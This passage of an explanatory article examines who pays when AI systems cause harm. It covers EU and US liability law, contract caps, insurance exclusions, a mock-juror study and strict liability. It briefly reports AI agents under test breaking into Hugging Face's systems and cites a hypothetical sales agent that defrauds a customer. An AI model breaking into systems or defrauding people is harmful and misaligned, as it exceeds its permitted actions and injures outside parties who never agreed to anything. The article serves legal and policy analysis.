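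A company cannot avoid a claim by calling its product general-purpose. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that a court judging whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale. A contract also cannot remove an injured person's rights under the Directive, so any disclaimer among the model maker, the integrator and the clinic would leave the patient's claim intact.

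It is less certain that courts will treat a bad summary as a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product when its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The advice was information, which is still not a product under the new Directive. A patient's lawyer would argue that the defect lay in the software that omitted the allergy. That seems the better reading of a law that expressly covers software, but no court has yet had to decide.

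The Directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer whose library is used in the summariser is exempt from such claims, but the integrator who sells the summariser remains liable for the library's defects. The Cyber Resilience Act divides security duties in a similar way. A large company that publishes weights to attract paying customers would find it harder to show that its release was non-commercial.

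A manufacturer that buys a software component from a small firm can also agree in the contract not to reclaim damages from that firm. This can protect a two-person company that sells a component to a hospital group, but not a two-person integrator that buys its model from a large company.

### The liability law that Europe dropped

The Directive lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but it does not cover companies' losses, discrimination or purely financial loss. If an AI agent broke into a business's systems during a test, the business would have to rely on national law and would usually have to prove fault.

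The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such cases easier. According to AI Standard of Care, an online guide, the directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about their AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of the rules had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement, and confirmed the withdrawal that October.

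The agent incidents have revived the idea. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, said that several members of the European Parliament, including Axel Voss, Brando Benifei and Kim van Sparrentak, saw gaps in the law. Under the proposal, claimants would still have needed to show fault, so model makers would not have had to pay whenever something went wrong. Its main benefit would have been access to evidence, which the weaker party in a supply chain usually lacks.

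### Negligence and the American model maker

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws, and state law varies. Colorado passed a law in May 2026 that replaces its earlier AI Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027. When someone brings a discrimination claim over an important decision that an automated system materially influenced, courts will divide fault between the system's developer and its deployer according to how much each was to blame (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). If a landlord used screening software that unlawfully rejected tenants, the court would have to examine both the software's design and the landlord's use of it. The rule covers only discrimination, so it would not help a patient with an allergic reaction.

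Most injury claims start with negligence law, which imposes a general duty to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only form of liability for accidental harm that clearly applies to AI developers at present. No state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product, and classifying it as one would allow stricter rules to apply. Negligence also covers conduct that product rules may not, such as a company's internal use of a model, its failure to protect the weights from theft, and many open-weight releases.

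A free release does not by itself change who is legally responsible. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, the legal scholar Bryan Choi argues that the belief that open-source developers are immune from liability comes from an old doctrine, now discredited, that shielded charities from lawsuits. A person who gives something away still has to take reasonable care. That may require little of a volunteer with no money, but a lot of a company that could have tested its model for dangerous abilities before publishing it.

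Negligence law also has gaps. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. The customer's loss is purely financial, and negligence law rarely imposes a duty to prevent such losses. Fraud law does not help either, since nobody intended the fraud. He proposes that courts recognise a duty not to carelessly release agents that do what would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, so that victims do not first have to pay experts to study the company's training methods.

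He also warns that liability may discourage safety research, because a company that looks for a flaw and finds one has created evidence that it knew about it, while a competitor that didn't look can say it did not know. This is one of his reasons for wanting outside bodies to check developers' work in advance.

### What courts ask about a supplier

American product liability law has a rule that resembles the neutrality argument. The maker of a multi-purpose component is generally not liable for a dangerous product that somebody else builds with it. But the maker can be liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in fitting the component into the product and this made the product defective.

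A federal court in Florida applied that rule to AI in 2025. After her 14-year-old son killed himself, a mother sued Google and Character Technologies, whose chatbot he had used. The judge let the case proceed against both companies, accepting that Google could be liable as a component maker if, as the mother alleged, it had substantially participated in building its models into the app. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether the allegation was true.

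In 2024 a federal judge in California drew a similar distinction when she allowed a claim that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. She contrasted software that takes part in deciding whom to reject with tools such as spreadsheets, which only carry out a rule the employer has chosen. She did not find that Workday had discriminated, but her ruling suggests that the more of a decision a product makes, the less likely courts are to treat its supplier as just a toolmaker. By that test, MCP is closer to the spreadsheet than the clinic's model is.

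A 2025 California law bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 the State of California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including the July break-in at Hugging Face. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that the state accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public about safety. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the break-in, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026).

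The case could show what care a model maker owes to strangers. Hugging Face was not a customer in these tests and had not agreed to anything, like the patient in the clinic. OpenAI also cannot blame a careless deployer, because it was running the agents itself.

For the same reason, the case may do little to clarify how to divide responsibility along a supply chain. A ruling that OpenAI should have monitored its own agents would not settle whether the company must monitor how a clinic's integrator uses its model. And because a state brought the suit, an injured person might not be able to win damages on the same facts even if the state wins.

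### How contracts move the cost

A contract binds only those who agree to it, so a patient who never dealt with the model maker can still sue it, whatever the integrator signed. But the contract affects who ultimately pays, because a company that has compensated the patient may want to recover some of the money from its supplier.

The standard terms that three large providers published in 2025 left integrators with most of this cost. OpenAI's business terms generally capped each side's liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Customers also had to cover claims against OpenAI that arose from the applications they built. Anthropic's commercial terms set a similar cap and made customers responsible for judging whether an output suited their purpose and whether a person should review it. Meta supplied its Llama models "as is", with no warranty, and its licence required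 users to protect Meta from other people's claims over their use of the models.

Suppose the integrator pays a model maker $20,000 a year, and a court orders the integrator to pay the patient $1 million. If their contract caps liability at 12 months' fees, the integrator could recover at most $20,000 from the model maker, even if the model caused the whole problem. If the integrator had built the summariser on Llama and the patient also sued Meta, the licence might require the integrator to cover Meta's costs. A firm with $200,000 cannot cover those costs, so the clause would do more to discourage small integrators than to protect Meta.

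The same providers accept more responsibility for copyright. Since 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised to defend many business customers if copyright owners sue them over model output, and Anthropic makes a similar promise. Customers worried about such claims, and only the provider knew what was in the training data. The maker of a general-purpose product can therefore promise to cover some of the harm it causes. The standard terms contain no comparable promise for patients injured by a faulty summary.

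Large customers can negotiate. The Pentagon bargained over Anthropic's terms for months, and a bank may be able to insist on a higher liability cap or a right to audit. Nguyen and colleagues leave how responsibility is divided between developer and deployer out of their study, partly because both are likely to be corporations that can settle it by contract. That is reasonable for their example, in which Microsoft built a chatbot on OpenAI's model, but not for a two-person integrator that accepts the terms without negotiating.

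### Insurers and AI exclusions

Insurance could pay the patient when the integrator cannot, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes a general business policy's cover for injury, property damage and defamation arising from generative AI. For some other policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion that applies to almost any use or development of AI.

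Insurers do not have to use these clauses, and a separate market for AI cover has started to grow. The start-up Armilla began selling policies backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters in 2025, and the reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Insurers that offer such cover will usually want to assess the system first, and a small firm may not be able to afford the cover. A clinic or integrator that renews its old policy may discover the exclusion only after a patient makes a claim.

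### How jurors reassign an AI system's blame

An AI system cannot be a defendant or pay damages. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment on what happens when people blame one anyway. They recruited 199 Americans online to act as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories about accidental harm, such as one in which an editor gave an author's confidential manuscript to an AI system that later leaked it.

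The participants first assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension check for both stories, 69 (36%) had blamed the AI at least once.

In their first answers about the manuscript, three participants divided responsibility the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their second answers differed. The last two columns show what each would mean for a victim who had lost $100,000.

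| What happened to the AI's 15% | Victim | Deployer | User | Total the victim can recover | Deployer's own share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer took all of it | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Everyone's share grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| It went to the victim and user, along with some of the deployer's share | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

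If the user has no money and each party pays only its own share, the victim gets the amount in the last column. Under joint and several liability, the victim could collect the total from the deployer.

Participants had blamed the AI in 97 answers. In 71 of these (73%), the victim, the user or both ended up with noticeably more blame than before. This figure assumes that the deployer should absorb all of the AI's blame, which is disputable, and the researchers do not insist on it. If everyone's share should instead grow in proportion, the victim or user received extra blame in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

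The smaller figure is fairer to cite, but it may still be too high. Participants may have changed some answers just because they were asked twice, and the researchers report no comparison group that could choose the AI both times. Participants also read short stories alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. The study had no separate model maker, so it cannot show whether blame moves up or down a supply chain. It does suggest that when people treat an AI system as a culprit, some of the cost can fall on the person harmed.

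Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. The risk that sympathetic jurors would invent some fault for a rich company so that the victim could collect seems low, though the experiment was too small to rule it out. In its last part, the researchers explained various liability rules and showed participants how the percentages of fault they assigned translated into money. Of 258 answers, 10 crossed a threshold that changed who would pay, compared with 3 of 131 from people who had not learned about the threshold. The proposal would not help when jurors shift blame to the victim, because the victim's share of fault still reduces the award.

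### Strict liability for the most capable models

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The traditional example is the owner of a tiger. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, reports growing interest in applying the rule to AI companies. Porcaro argues that advanced AI fits an existing category in American law, "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting, because it poses some risk to digital infrastructure that no precaution can fully remove.

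Strict liability would spare victims from having to prove what went wrong inside a model. It would also give makers a reason to look for precautions that no court has yet required. A large maker can also insure against injuries and spread the cost among all its customers, as Justice Roger Traynor reasoned about manufacturers in a 1944 case over an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. That argument is weaker where insurers exclude AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability could become an obstacle to using AI agents if companies could not manage or insure the risk.

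American courts usually reserve the ultrahazardous category for activities that are uncommon and remain dangerous even with reasonable care. Nearly half of American adults had used an AI chatbot by June 2026, so ordinary use hardly qualifies, though testing an agent that can break into other companies' computers might. The doctrine therefore fits a frontier developer's own experiments better than the clinic's summariser.

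Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability leaves out the benefits a model brings to people who never pay its maker. Suppose a model that finds software flaws prevents $10 million of damage and helps criminals cause $2 million. If its maker earns $1 million and has to pay for the $2 million, it will withdraw the model, and the public will be $8 million worse off. Under negligence, a court could weigh those benefits when deciding whether releasing the model was reasonable.

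Makers of open-weight models are especially exposed to liability because they charge no fee that they could raise to cover it. If 10,000 organisations run a free model and each copy causes an average of $50 of harm a year, a maker liable for that harm would owe $500,000 a year while earning nothing from the copies. It would probably stop publishing weights or publish only weak models. Integrators and hospitals would then lose the independence of running their own copies. A legislature could exempt open models, but large companies might use the exemption to avoid liability.

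Kahn also suggests that AI companies might move into their customers' business. In the clinic example, if the integrator skips its allergy check, the expected harm is $50,000 a year, which the model maker would have to pay for under strict liability. If the model maker built the summariser and ran the check itself, the expected harm would be $10,000. A model maker that cannot trust or inspect its customers may therefore prefer to replace them. Patients might be safer, but the two-person integrator would be out of business, and the few companies whose power Howard feared would hold more of the market.

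Some critics think the United States owes much of its innovation to limited liability. Hyperdimensional lists COVID vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and the internet as technologies that benefited from legal waivers. However, some of these arrangements still include compensation for people who are hurt. American launch companies must carry insurance or show that they can pay for damage to the public, up to a limit, and the government may cover losses above it. This keeps the cost from falling on people on the ground, who did not choose to take part in the launch. A similar rule for frontier AI developers would cap their liability while keeping money available for the people their models injure, as long as insurers were willing to cover them.
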